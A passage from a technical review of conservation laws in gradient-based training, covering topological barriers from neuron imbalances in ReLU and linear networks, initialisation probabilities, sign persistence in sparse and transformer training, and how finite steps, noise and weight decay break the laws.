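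- With several inputs and one output, the bottlenecks are the neurons of the last hidden layer. The invariant set is connected exactly when none of them has a negative imbalance, whatever the imbalances in earlier layers.

With a single input and no biases, the neurons of the first hidden layer are in-bottlenecks, and a positive imbalance creates the barrier, as in two-layer networks.

A classifier for two classes can therefore have the barrier or avoid it, depending on its last layer. The last hidden neurons are bottlenecks if the network computes one score and uses the sign, but not if it computes one score per class. Pruning, which deletes connections to make a network smaller, can create bottlenecks, because a neuron left with one outgoing connection is a bottleneck even if the network has a thousand outputs. This could matter if training continues after pruning.

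### Experiments with deeper networks

Nurisso and colleagues also trained a fully connected network with 10 layers and half a million parameters to add two numbers between 0 and 1. They compared four initialisations that differed only in the output weights of the last hidden layer. When the neurons in that layer had negative imbalances and negative output weights, the training loss stayed high.

They found the same in networks with one output on two real tasks. One network, with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons, classified handwritten MNIST digits by whether they were at least 5. The other, with hidden layers of 20, 50 and 20, classified images as cats or dogs using features from a pretrained image model. Both easily reached a low training loss unless they started in a component where no weights could predict both classes, for example because all last-layer output weights were negative.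 So depth doesn't remove the barrier, though the researchers again set the signs and imbalances on purpose.

In the addition task, the barrier also depends on the lack of a bias on the final output. For inputs between 0 and 1,

$$x_1 + x_2 = 2 - \max(0,\, 2 - x_1 - x_2),$$

so a single neuron with output weight $-1$ can compute the target if the network can add 2 at the end. As in two-layer networks, no conservation law restricts this output bias.

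In deep networks, an output bias helps far beyond this example. A two-layer network with an output bias and only negative output weights can compute only concave functions, whose graphs never bend upwards. With more layers, the input to a last-layer neuron can be a more complicated function. Let $f$ be any continuous target on a bounded set of inputs, and choose a bias $b$ above its largest value. Then $b - f$ is positive, and a last-layer neuron can approximate it if the earlier layers are wide enough. With an output weight of $-1$ and an output bias of $b$, the network then approximates $b - (b - f) = f$. Nurisso and colleagues conclude that initialisation can remove a ReLU network's ability to approximate arbitrary functions. Fixed signs in the last layer don't have this effect in deep networks with a trainable output bias and enough width, though gradient flow may still fail to find the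 solution.

### The determinant barrier in deep linear networks

Deep linear networks can have a barrier even with many outputs. For every pair of neighbouring layers, gradient flow conserves the whole matrix $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1} - W_l W_l^\top$. An initialisation is balanced if all these matrices are zero. Bah and colleagues prove that if the initialisation is balanced and the training inputs span the input space, the rank of the product $W = W_L \cdots W_1$ stays constant at all finite times.

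If the product is square and invertible at the start, it stays invertible at every finite time, so its determinant is never zero and can't change sign. The rank may drop in the limit of infinite time, which would make the determinant zero. Even in that limit, gradient flow can't reach a target matrix whose determinant has the opposite sign to that of the initial product.

With one neuron per layer, we can see what depth contributes. Let $p$ be the product of the $L$ weights and $\varphi$ its target. In a balanced start all weights have the same magnitude, $|p|^{1/L}$, and under half the squared error the product obeys

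$$\frac{dp}{dt} = L\,|p|^{2 - 2/L}\,(\varphi - p).$$

For $L = 1$ the first factor is 1, and $p$ passes through zero to reach a target of the opposite sign. For two or more layers, the factor shrinks at least in proportion to $|p|$, so $p$ approaches zero but never reaches it. This is why the start $(1, -1)$ fails in the smallest linear network.

Extra hidden neurons don't remove the barrier, because the theorem holds for hidden layers of any width. One extra neuron is enough to join all global minima into a single connected set, but a balanced initialisation with the wrong sign still can't reach any of them.

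The barrier depends on exact balance. Bah and colleagues give the example of a two-weight network that starts at $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = 1$ with a target of 1. The product of its weights is zero at first and nonzero immediately afterwards, so the rank rises from 0 to 1. Independent random weights have probability zero of being exactly balanced, but a positive probability of giving a ReLU neuron a negative imbalance.

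It also matters whether the product has room to turn. *Global Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks with A One-neuron Layer* (2022) treats networks whose product has rank one because one layer has a single neuron. Such a product has one input direction $v$ and one output direction $u$. Let $v_1$ and $u_1$ be the corresponding directions of the best solution. Under the paper's assumptions, which include a nonzero initial product, gradient flow misses the best solution only if

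$$u\cdot u_1 + v \cdot v_1 = 0$$

holds exactly at the start. If the input and output are single numbers, each direction is just a sign, and the equation holds for every start with the wrong sign. In higher dimensions the directions can rotate, and only an exact coincidence stops training.

### Starting from the identity

People do choose exactly balanced starts. A common choice in theoretical work sets every layer to the identity matrix, so the network initially returns its input unchanged. *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets* (2020) points out that this is equivalent to setting all weights to zero at the start in a linear residual network, where each layer adds $Wx$ to its input $x$.

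Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, found that starting from the identity fails for more targets than the determinant barrier excludes. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the target matrix $\Phi$ is symmetric. If the number of layers is even and $\Phi$ has a negative eigenvalue $-\lambda$, so it reverses some direction and scales it by $\lambda$, then the loss never falls below $\lambda^2/2$. This holds for gradient descent with any step sizes, and adding a penalty that pulls the layers towards the identity doesn't change this.

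The proof uses the layers' eigenvalues. All layers start equal and receive equal updates, so they stay equal, and they keep the same eigenvectors as $\Phi$. If each layer has an eigenvalue $\mu$, the corresponding eigenvalue of the product is $\mu^L$. For even $L$, $\mu^L$ can't be negative, so it stays at least $\lambda$ away from $-\lambda$.

A target with two negative eigenvalues can have a positive determinant, and then the determinant doesn't explain the failure. In two dimensions, for example, $\Phi = -I$ turns every input by 180° and has determinant 1. An $L$-layer network could compute it by turning the input by $180°/L$ in each layer. But clockwise and anticlockwise turns work equally well, so when every layer starts at the identity, the gradient doesn't turn the layers either way. Gradient flow shrinks them towards zero instead, and the loss falls only from 4 to 1.

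Bartlett and colleagues prove that training from the identity succeeds if all eigenvalues of the symmetric target are positive, the network has enough layers, and the steps are small enough. The number of steps needed grows only polynomially with depth.

A small random perturbation of the identity lets training escape, but slowly. Wu, Wang and Ma (2019), in *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks*, cite an earlier proof that with one neuron per layer and a target of $-1$, the number of steps grows exponentially with depth. But in experiments with 25 dimensions, the number grew only polynomially.

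Wu and colleagues propose a start that avoids the problem, with the last layer at zero and all others at the identity. The conservation law for the last two layers then reads

$$W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top = I + W_L^\top W_L.$$

The right-hand side is never smaller than the identity, so $W_{L-1}$ can't become singular, and the laws for the earlier layers ensure that the product of the first $L-1$ layers can't either. The last layer can therefore always reduce the error, whatever signs its weights need to take. Wu and colleagues prove that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, the loss under gradient flow at time $t$ is at most $e^{-2t}$ times its initial value, for every target matrix and depth. For gradient descent with a suitably small learning rate, the number of steps needed grows no faster than $L^3$.

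Their two-weight example has a target of $-1$. Gradient descent spends a long time near the saddle at $(0, 0)$ when it starts from $(0.999, 1.001)$, close to the identity, but reaches a minimum without that delay when it starts from $(1, 0)$. Under gradient flow, $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays at 1 in the second run, so it ends near $(1.27, -0.79)$.

In a ReLU network, the same choice would give every neuron in the last hidden layer incoming weights of length 1 and outgoing weights of zero, so its imbalance would be 1. These imbalances determine whether a fully connected network with one output has a barrier, so the initialisation that helps linear networks also removes the topological barrier in ReLU networks.

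### Residual networks and transformers

The graph theorem doesn't cover some parts of modern architectures, such as attention layers and skip connections without weights. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) derives conservation laws for many of these parts.

A skip connection around a block of layers leaves the block's laws unchanged. The input it adds doesn't depend on the block's weights, so the output responds to changes in those weights exactly as before. In a residual network of two-layer ReLU blocks, each hidden neuron therefore keeps its usual imbalance. But Marcotte and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the weights, residual ReLU networks have no law involving only the last weights of one block and the first weights of the next. Rescaling what one block adds would not rescale what the skip connection carries past it, so the next block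 can't undo the change.

An attention layer lets each token, such as a word or part of a word, draw information from the others. With one row of $X$ per token, a single attention head computes

$$\operatorname{softmax}(XQ^\top K X^\top)\,X V^\top O,$$

where softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each of the matrices $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ has $r$ rows (the head's dimension) and $D$ columns (the model's dimension). The output depends on $Q$ and $K$ only through $Q^\top K$, so we can multiply $Q$ by any invertible matrix $A$ and $K$ by $(A^\top)^{-1}$ without effect. The same goes for $V$ and $O$. Gradient flow conserves

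$$QQ^\top - KK^\top \qquad\text{and}\qquad VV^\top - OO^\top.$$

Marcotte and colleagues prove that a single head with more than two tokens has no other independent laws at typical weights. With several heads, each head has its own pair of laws, but whether there are other independent laws is an open problem.

Marcotte and colleagues don't count the components of the resulting sets in their main analysis, but for each block the count follows from a short argument. Take $Q$ and $K$, and let $C$ be the initial value of $QQ^\top - KK^\top$. The possible values of $S = KK^\top$ are the symmetric matrices for which neither $S$ nor $S + C$ has a negative eigenvalue, and these form a convex set. For each such $S$, the possible weights are

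$$K = S^{1/2}\,U_1, \qquad Q = (S + C)^{1/2}\,U_2,$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are any $r \times D$ matrices whose rows have length 1 and are mutually orthogonal. When $r < D$, such matrices form a connected set, because their rows can rotate into the unused dimensions. The set of all $Q$ and $K$ with the same $C$ is therefore connected too. In multi-head attention, $r$ is usually much smaller than $D$.

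| Part of the network | Conserved quantity | When the set is connected |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron of a ReLU block | squared norm of incoming minus outgoing weights | at least two weights on each side |
| Hidden channel of a convolutional ReLU block | squared norm of incoming minus outgoing filters | at least two weights on each side |
| Attention head | $QQ^\top - KK^\top$ and $VV^\top - OO^\top$ | $r < D$ |
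| Final layer with softmax | for each input to the layer, the sum of its outgoing weights | always |

These laws involve separate sets of weights. If every part meets its condition, as parts of ordinary size do, the set defined by all the laws together is a product of connected sets, so it is connected. In this respect, a residual network is closer to a stack of two-layer networks with many outputs than to a plain deep network. Even when a final layer reduces everything to one number, a neuron in the last block still has an outgoing weight for each of the block's outputs, so it isn't a bottleneck.

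There could be further laws that involve several blocks at once. Marcotte and colleagues checked numerically for residual networks with two blocks and found none, except when the blocks pass on only a single number. Their transformer model, however, has plain ReLU blocks and no normalisation layers, and current transformers differ from it in ways that change the symmetries:

- Many use GELU, which has no rescaling symmetry, so a plain GELU block has no imbalance to conserve.
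- Others use gated blocks, in which each neuron multiplies an activation by a second weighted sum. Rescaling the weights of that second sum against the outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, so the difference of their squared norms is conserved.
- Rotary position encodings rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Only transformations compatible with these rotations remain symmetries, which leaves fewer laws for $Q$ and $K$.
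- Normalisation can add a law that links the blocks. If every block and the final layer normalise their input, then multiplying the token embeddings and everything the blocks add to them by the same positive number leaves the output unchanged. Gradient flow then conserves the sum of the squares of all the weights that produce these contributions.

The last law couples weights from every block, so the invariant set is no longer a simple product, and the argument above doesn't determine whether it is connected.

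## How often do standard initialisations produce a trapped start?

The experiments so far used deliberately chosen signs and imbalances. The barrier matters in practice only if random initialisation also produces it. Whether it does depends on how large the output weights are compared with the incoming ones.

### The chance of a pathological neuron

We consider a two-layer ReLU network with $d$ inputs, $n$ hidden neurons and one output. The initial weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, with variance $\sigma_1^2$ for the incoming weights and $\sigma_2^2$ for the output weights. Neuron $k$, with incoming weights $w_k$ and output weight $a_k$, is pathological if $a_k^2 > \lVert w_k\rVert^2$.

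To find how likely this is, divide each side by its typical size and form the ratio

$$R = \frac{a_k^2/\sigma_2^2}{\lVert w_k\rVert^2/(d\sigma_1^2)}.$$

The top is the square of one standard normal number, and the bottom is the average of $d$ such squares. Their ratio follows the F-distribution with 1 and $d$ degrees of freedom. Let $F_d(x)$ be the probability that $R$ is at most $x$. The neuron is harmless when $R$ is below $d\sigma_1^2/\sigma_2^2$, and the invariant set is connected only if all $n$ neurons are harmless. Nurisso and colleagues therefore obtain

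$$P(\text{at least one pathological neuron}) = 1 - F_d\!\left(\frac{d\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_2^2}\right)^{n}.$$

Shrinking all weights by the same factor doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the ratio of the variances. A bias that starts at zero adds nothing to the imbalance, so $d$ includes only the weights drawn at random.

### Kaiming and Xavier initialisation

Kaiming initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. This keeps signals roughly the same size from layer to layer. Here $\sigma_1^2 = 2/d$ and $\sigma_2^2 = 2/n$, so the probability becomes $1 - F_d(n)^n$.

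With two inputs, we can work this out by hand. The squared length of the incoming weights then exceeds a value $s$ with probability $e^{-s/(2\sigma_1^2)}$. Setting $s = a_k^2$ and averaging over the output weight gives the chance that a neuron is harmless:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+2}}.$$

The invariant set is therefore disconnected with probability

$$1 - \left(\frac{n}{n+2}\right)^{n/2},$$

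which is 50% for two neurons and about 60% for ten. It approaches $1 - 1/e \approx 63\%$ as the network gets wider.

Xavier initialisation sets the variance of a layer's weights to 2 divided by the layer's number of inputs plus its number of outputs, so $\sigma_1^2 = 2/(d+n)$ and $\sigma_2^2 = 2/(n+1)$. In a wide network, this makes the output weights larger, relative to the incoming ones, than under Kaiming initialisation.

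| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Disconnected, Kaiming | Disconnected, Xavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 57% |
| 2 | 10 | 60% | 97% |
| 2 | 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 34% | 27% |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 34% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.02% | 72% |
| 100 | 100 | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% |

For very narrow networks, Nurisso and colleagues' formula doesn't quite support their conclusion that the probability quickly falls to zero for large $d$, whatever the number of neurons. Under Kaiming initialisation, the squared length of a neuron's incoming weights settles near 2 as $d$ grows, but the square of its output weight can still exceed that by chance. The probability therefore has a positive limit, which is 29% for two neurons, 1.6% for ten and practically zero for 100.

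In a deeper fully connected network with one output, only the last hidden layer matters, so $d$ becomes the width of the layer before it. The digit classifier discussed earlier has 50 neurons in that layer and 10 in the last hidden layer, so Kaiming initialisation would produce at least one pathological neuron about 3% of the time.

### From a disconnected set to a trapped start

A disconnected invariant set is a problem only if the component where training starts contains no solution. With two inputs, two neurons and Kaiming initialisation, each neuron is pathological with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt2 \approx 29\%$, and its output weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. We can then apply the earlier condition about missing signs to the three example targets.

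| Target | Which starts have no solution in their component | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| $-(x_1+x_2)$ on the unit square | both neurons pathological and positive | 2% |
| $\max(0,x_1) - \max(0,x_2)$ | both pathological, with equal signs | 4% |
| $\max(0,x_1) + \max(0,x_2)$ | at least one pathological and negative | 27% |

So half of all starts have a disconnected invariant set, but only about one in fifty is trapped when the target is $-(x_1+x_2)$. With ten neurons, the set is disconnected in 60% of cases, but the chance that all ten output weights are stuck at positive values is below one in a trillion.

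The last target has a much higher risk because it needs both neurons to be positive. The same problem can occur in larger networks with no spare neurons. Suppose a target with two inputs needs ten neurons with positive output weights and no others. A network with exactly ten neurons is trapped in 36% of starts, since one pathological neuron with a negative output weight is enough to trap it. An eleventh neuron lowers this to 7%, and a twelfth to 0.9%. Nurisso and colleagues likewise expect the obstruction to be unlikely in practice when a network has more neurons than the task requires and uses a suitable initialisation.

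These probabilities count only starts from which no solution is reachable in principle. Training can also fail from other starts, for instance because neurons switch off.

### Other ways to choose the starting weights

Other conventions can fix many more signs. If $\sigma_2^2 = d\sigma_1^2$, the output weight has the same typical size as the vector of incoming weights. With many inputs, the length of that vector hardly varies, so a neuron is pathological when its normally distributed output weight is more than one standard deviation from zero, which happens for about 32% of neurons. A wide network then almost certainly has a disconnected invariant set, but also plenty of neurons of each sign.

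A start fixes the sign of every output weight if it is exactly balanced or its output weights are larger than balance requires. In one example from Boursier and Flammarion, every output weight is $\pm\lambda/\sqrt n$, where $\lambda$ sets the overall scale, and the incoming weights come from a ball of radius $\lambda/\sqrt n$. Every neuron is then pathological with probability one.

At the opposite extreme, all output weights start at zero, which makes every imbalance positive. The network initially outputs zero everywhere, and the training data determine which way each output weight moves first.

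The table compares these conventions for ten inputs and ten hidden neurons. The last column gives the chance of a trapped start when the target needs one negative output weight.

| Initialisation | Neurons with a fixed sign | At least one fixed sign | All ten fixed at positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiming | 1% | 10% | about $10^{-23}$ |
| Xavier | 4% | 34% | about $10^{-17}$ |
| Equal typical size | 34% | 98% | about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
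| Exactly balanced, with random signs | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Output weights at zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Trapped starts are rare even when every sign is fixed, so an ordinary dense network avoids them mostly because it has enough neurons of each sign.

### Wrong signs in sparse networks

Sparse networks, which keep only a small share of their connections after pruning, have less of this protection. Researchers would like to train such a network from the start, without training the dense one first. But if they keep the mask (the pattern of surviving connections) and draw new random weights, the network usually performs worse than one pruned during or after dense training.

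Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, showed that training can fail because of the weights' initial signs. They studied a single neuron with normally distributed inputs, a balanced start and the target $\max(0, x_1)$. If a mask removes every input except $x_1$, the neuron learns the target only when its incoming and output weights both start positive, so with random signs training fails at least three times in four. If the other inputs stay connected, the weight on $x_1$ can change from negative to positive, and training succeeds whenever the output weight starts positive.

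Two pruning methods differ in this way. Both repeatedly train the network and delete its smallest weights. Iterative magnitude pruning then returns the surviving weights to their initial values, while learning rate rewinding keeps their trained values and restarts only the learning-rate schedule. Gadhikar and Burkholz used each method to reduce a neuron's ten inputs to one over three rounds of pruning, with ten runs for each combination of initial signs. Iterative magnitude pruning succeeded only when the output weight and the relevant incoming weight had both started positive. Learning rate rewinding succeeded whenever the output weight had started positive, because it kept the sign that the incoming weight had learned before pruning.

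Of these two sign problems, only the one with the output weight comes from the imbalance. If the incoming weight is negative, the neuron is active only where $x_1$ is negative. The target is zero there, so training shrinks the neuron's output towards zero. The incoming weight never becomes positive, whatever the imbalance.

### A method that changes the conserved quantity

Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, proposed a method called Sign-In to free the output weight. It replaces each weight $\theta$ with a product $pq$ of two trainable numbers, where $p^2 - q^2 = \beta$ for some positive $\beta$. Under gradient flow on $p$ and $q$, $\theta$ moves $\sqrt{4\theta^2 + \beta^2}$ times as fast as it otherwise would. (The paper writes this factor as $\sqrt{\theta^2 + \beta}$, which has a similar effect.) The method resets $\beta$ at intervals because noise and weight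 decay shrink it.

The new speeds also change the conservation law. The rescaling symmetry still makes the products of weights and gradients cancel, but each neuron now conserves

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \sqrt{4w_i^2 + \beta^2} - \sqrt{4a^2 + \beta^2}$$

between resets, instead of its imbalance. Take $\beta = 1$ and a balanced neuron with incoming weights $(1, 1)$ and output weight $-\sqrt2$. Ordinary gradient flow can't change the sign of its output weight. With Sign-In, the conserved quantity is $2\sqrt5 - 3 \approx 1.47$. When the output weight is zero, the sum over the incoming weights must be 2.47. This is more than 2, its value when both incoming weights vanish, so the output weight can cross zero while the neuron still has nonzero incoming weights.

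With one input, the two terms cancel at a balanced start, and the output weight can reach zero only if the incoming weight does too. This explains why Gadhikar and colleagues need a larger $\beta$ for the output weight in their one-input theorem. They also prove that no continuously differentiable reparameterisation can make a negative incoming weight positive in this case, because both gradients vanish when that weight reaches zero.

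The researchers tested each of the four sign combinations with 100 runs. The target was again $\max(0, x_1)$, and $w_1$ is the weight on $x_1$.

| Start | One input | Five inputs | One input, Sign-In | Five inputs, Sign-In |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a > 0$, $w_1 > 0$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $a < 0$, $w_1 > 0$ | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| $a > 0$, $w_1 < 0$ | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| $a < 0$, $w_1 < 0$ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

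Extra inputs correct the incoming sign and Sign-In corrects the output sign, so together they solve all four cases, though with only two inputs the combination sometimes failed when the output weight started negative.

In a further experiment, the target was a three-neuron network with two inputs and random output signs. A three-neuron network that started with only positive output weights failed to learn it. Sign-In usually overcame such failures. A dense network of 20 neurons also learned the target. Its neurons started in pairs with opposite output weights, so both signs were present.

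### A mask gives neurons fixed roles

A mask can also remove the permuted copies of a solution. For example, suppose the target is $\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$ and a mask connects neuron 1 only to $x_1$ and neuron 2 only to $x_2$. Neuron 1 must then have a positive output weight and neuron 2 a negative one, because exchanging the neurons would give weights that don't fit the mask. If the start is balanced, none of the four weights can change sign, and only one start in sixteen has the right signs. Without the mask, half of all balanced starts have a solution available.

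In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested whether such mismatches explain why masks don't transfer to new random weights. They trained two dense networks, A and B, from different starts and pruned A to find a mask. They matched the neurons of A to the neurons of B that responded most similarly to the data, and reordered the mask accordingly. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sparse training of B worked better with the reordered mask than with the original, and the gap grew with the share of deleted weights.

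The reordered mask performed poorly with B's initial weights and did better with weights from a few epochs (passes through the data) into B's dense training. The method helps to explain the problem, but it doesn't save computation because the matching requires training B in full.

### Signs in large image classifiers

Gadhikar and colleagues measured the importance of the signs of the weights in ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet dataset. They used masks from AC/DC, RiGL and STR, three methods that draw on information from dense training. Each mask removed 90% of the weights. They then retrained the sparse networks from different starting weights.

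| Starting weights | AC/DC mask | RiGL mask | STR mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned signs, random magnitudes | 74.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| Random signs, learned magnitudes | 70.9% | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Random signs and magnitudes | 70.6% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy of the original method | 74.7% | 73.8% | 73.7% |

The learned signs were enough to recover the original accuracy, while the learned magnitudes helped little. The signs also settled early. Using those from epoch 10 gave accuracy within one percentage point of the original for AC/DC and RiGL, and within two for STR.

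This is strong evidence that good signs help sparse training, but weak evidence for the topological barrier. ResNet-50 has an output for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a neuron can cause the barrier only if pruning leaves it with a single outgoing or incoming connection. If a neuron has 100 outgoing connections and pruning removes each with 90% probability, exactly one survives in about 0.03% of cases. With 99% probability, this rises to 37%, so the barrier could matter more in extremely sparse layers.

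The weights also don't behave as if a barrier kept them from changing sign. When Gadhikar and colleagues trained the masks from new random weights, many signs continued to flip after the first ten epochs, but they didn't settle on a good combination. Gadhikar and Burkholz found that networks can recover from bad signs. They reversed 80% of the signs in each layer after pruning 83% of the weights, and networks trained with learning rate rewinding recovered in later rounds on CIFAR-10, and more slowly on the harder CIFAR-100.

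Results with Sign-In also indicate how much the conserved quantities contribute. On ImageNet with 90% of the weights removed at random, Sign-In raised accuracy from 71.6% to 72.2%. With the AC/DC mask and random starting weights, it gained only 0.3 points, whereas learned signs gain about four. With the STR mask, accuracy fell by half a point. Sign-In also affects training in other ways, so its gains may not come from removing barriers.

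More recent work also suggests that good signs come mainly from dense training. *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) reports that the signs of most surviving weights in a ResNet-18 stabilise by the end of the warm-up, and that later corrections occur mainly while all weights are being trained. The optimiser in *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* (2025) produced more sign flips than Sign-In and improved sparse training on ImageNet.

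### Most signs persist in dense networks too

A weight can keep its initial sign throughout training even if no barrier prevents the sign from changing. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, tracked the weights of transformer language models during ordinary dense training and found that most kept their initial signs. Their explanation, which doesn't involve a conservation law, is that a small training step can change a weight's sign only when the weight is already close to zero, and most weights rarely get that close.

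Their theory bounds the probability that a weight changes sign at least $k$ times, moving well away from zero after each change, by roughly $h\,g^{k-1}$. $h$ is the chance that the weight ever comes close to zero, and $g$ bounds the chance that it returns close to zero after moving away. In models with about 30 million to more than 10 billion weights, their estimates of $h$ and $g$ were lower for larger models.

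These weights could change sign if doing so lowered the loss enough, whereas a pathological neuron's output weight can't change sign under gradient flow, however much the loss would fall. Telling the two cases apart requires computing the imbalances or testing whether a different start with the same architecture reaches a lower loss.

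## Do the barriers survive real optimisers?

Gradient flow keeps every imbalance exactly constant, but real optimisers take finite steps and estimate gradients from small batches. They often add weight decay, momentum or a separate step size for each weight. A trapped initialisation can escape if these differences raise a pathological neuron's imbalance above zero, or if a single step carries that neuron's output weight across zero.

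### What one step does to the imbalance

A gradient descent step of size $h$ changes a neuron's incoming weights from $w$ to $w - h g_w$ and its output weight from $a$ to $a - h g_a$, where $g_w$ and $g_a$ are the gradients for these weights. Expanding the squares gives the new imbalance:

$$c' = c - 2h\,(w\cdot g_w - a\,g_a) + h^2\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_a^2\big).$$

The rescaling symmetry makes the middle term zero, so the imbalance changes by exactly $h^2(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_a^2)$.

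In a network with one output, we can also tell in which direction it changes. Let $D$ again be minus the average of the training inputs on which the neuron is on, each weighted by the slope of the loss. Then $g_w = -aD$ and $g_a = -w\cdot D$. Since $(w \cdot D)^2$ is at most $\lVert w\rVert^2\lVert D\rVert^2$, it follows that

$$c' \ge (1 - h^2\lVert D\rVert^2)\,c.$$

If $c$ is negative, the right-hand side is larger than $c$ whenever $D$ isn't zero, so gradient descent raises a pathological neuron's imbalance at every such step, whatever the step size. If $c$ is zero or positive, it can't become negative as long as $h\lVert D\rVert \le 1$, so small steps never create a pathological neuron. The same holds for the last hidden layer of a deeper network with one output, with the previous layer's outputs in place of the inputs.

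For example, a neuron with $w = (2, -1)$ and $a = 2.25$ has an imbalance of $-0.0625$. If the only training example has input $(1, 1)$ and desired output 1.25, the neuron outputs 2.25, and the gradients of half the squared error are $(2.25, 2.25)$ for $w$ and 1 for $a$. A gradient step with learning rate 0.1 gives $w = (1.775, -1.225)$ and $a = 2.15$, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.002. The imbalance rises by $0.01 \times (10.125 - 1) \approx 0.091$, to about 0.029, so one ordinary step is enough to make the neuron harmless.

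### Jumping across zero

A step changes the output weight by $h\,w\cdot D$. For a pathological neuron, $\lVert w\rVert$ is smaller than $|a|$, so the output weight can cross zero in one step only if $h\lVert D\rVert > 1$. A step that large also reverses the sign of $w \cdot D$, so with a single training example the neuron always switches off when its output weight crosses zero. For example, a step of size 1 takes the one-neuron network from its starting point $(w, a) = (1, -2)$ to $(-5, 1)$, where the output weight has the right sign but the neuron is off and the loss stays at 0.5.

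With more examples, a jump can succeed. Let the target be $\max(0, -x)$, with training inputs $1$ and $-1$, and start again from $(1, -2)$. Under gradient flow, $w$ shrinks towards zero and the average loss levels off at 0.25. Here $D = 1$, and a gradient descent step of 2.5 leads to $(-4, 0.5)$. The neuron is now active at $-1$, and its output has the right sign. If the step size then drops to 0.1, training reaches zero loss. If it stayed at 2.5, training would not settle, because the nearby minimum is too sharp.

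### How far imbalances drift

In full-batch gradient descent, the fall in the loss limits the drift. If the loss is smooth and the step size $h$ is at most one over its sharpness, each step lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac{h}{2}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$. Summing over all steps shows that no imbalance can change by more than $2h$ times the total fall in the loss. If a two-class classifier starts with a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and trains with a step size of 0.01, each imbalance can therefore change by at most 0.014.

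The change per step is proportional to $h^2$, but this bound is proportional to $h$ because training needs more steps when they are smaller. Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, measured the total drift in small networks and found that it grew as $h^{1.1}$ to $h^{1.6}$, depending on the architecture, loss and width. All runs had the same number of steps, so the exponent would be 1 if training had finished and 2 if it had barely begun. The bound no longer applies at the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovers around $2/h$, and Medeiros found that the drift stopped following a clean power law there.

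*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020), the early large-scale study, trained the image classifier VGG-16 on the Tiny ImageNet dataset for 100 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 256. The imbalances changed visibly during training, often irregularly, so the conservation law did not hold. But the changes closely matched the predictions of a formula that adds the finite-step drift to the effect of weight decay.

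In their 2025 paper, Marcotte and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without momentum or weight decay, with ten runs at each of several learning rates from 0.001 to 0.005. The relative error in the conserved quantity of the first residual block stayed small and grew in proportion to the square of the learning rate. The same was true of the query and key matrices of a transformer trained to classify film reviews.

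However, these runs lasted only 50 steps, and the ResNet measurement summed over all channels of a block, so opposite changes could cancel. Medeiros also compared whole layers. The barrier depends on each neuron keeping its imbalance, which a nearly constant sum doesn't guarantee. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) extends such measurements to SGD on ImageNet and the text dataset WikiText-103, and again finds that the error grows with the learning rate.

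### Minibatch noise

Random batches do not change the imbalance to first order in the step size. As Kunin and colleagues point out, the loss on each batch has the same rescaling symmetry as the full loss, so every batch gradient is orthogonal to the rescaling direction. The exact one-step formula therefore holds for SGD too, with batch gradients in place of full ones. In a network with one output, every batch raises a pathological neuron's imbalance or leaves it unchanged.

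Noise does make the drift last longer. Full-batch gradients vanish at a minimum, but the gradients of individual batches usually don't if the network can't fit every example, and trapped runs commonly can't. The drift can then continue for as long as training does. Marcotte and colleagues prove that the expected drift is at most proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes, if the gradients stay bounded. At a constant step size, this bound grows with every step. If $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_a^2$ averages 0.01, an imbalance of $-1$ takes 10,000 steps to disappear at $h = 0.1$, but 100 million at $h = 0.001$. If the step size shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps, the sum stays finite and the drift may never be large enough to remove the imbalance.

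We can estimate where the noise would lead by assuming that $D$ has no preferred direction. With $d$ inputs, the average change per step is then

$$h^2\lVert D\rVert^2\Big(a^2 - \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{d}\Big),$$

which stays positive until $\lVert w\rVert^2 = d\,a^2$. With several inputs, the noise would push the neuron well beyond zero imbalance. Real batches are less even-handed, because $D$ includes only inputs on which the neuron is on. Noise can't help a neuron that is off on every training example.

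### Weight decay shrinks the imbalance but keeps its sign

Nurisso and colleagues list regularisation among the limits of their 2024 theory because a penalty on the weights breaks the rescaling symmetry. The imbalance is indeed no longer constant, but this alone doesn't remove the barrier. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$ on all weights, gradient flow becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -g_w - \lambda w, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -g_a - \lambda a.$$

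The loss gradients cancel as before, which leaves

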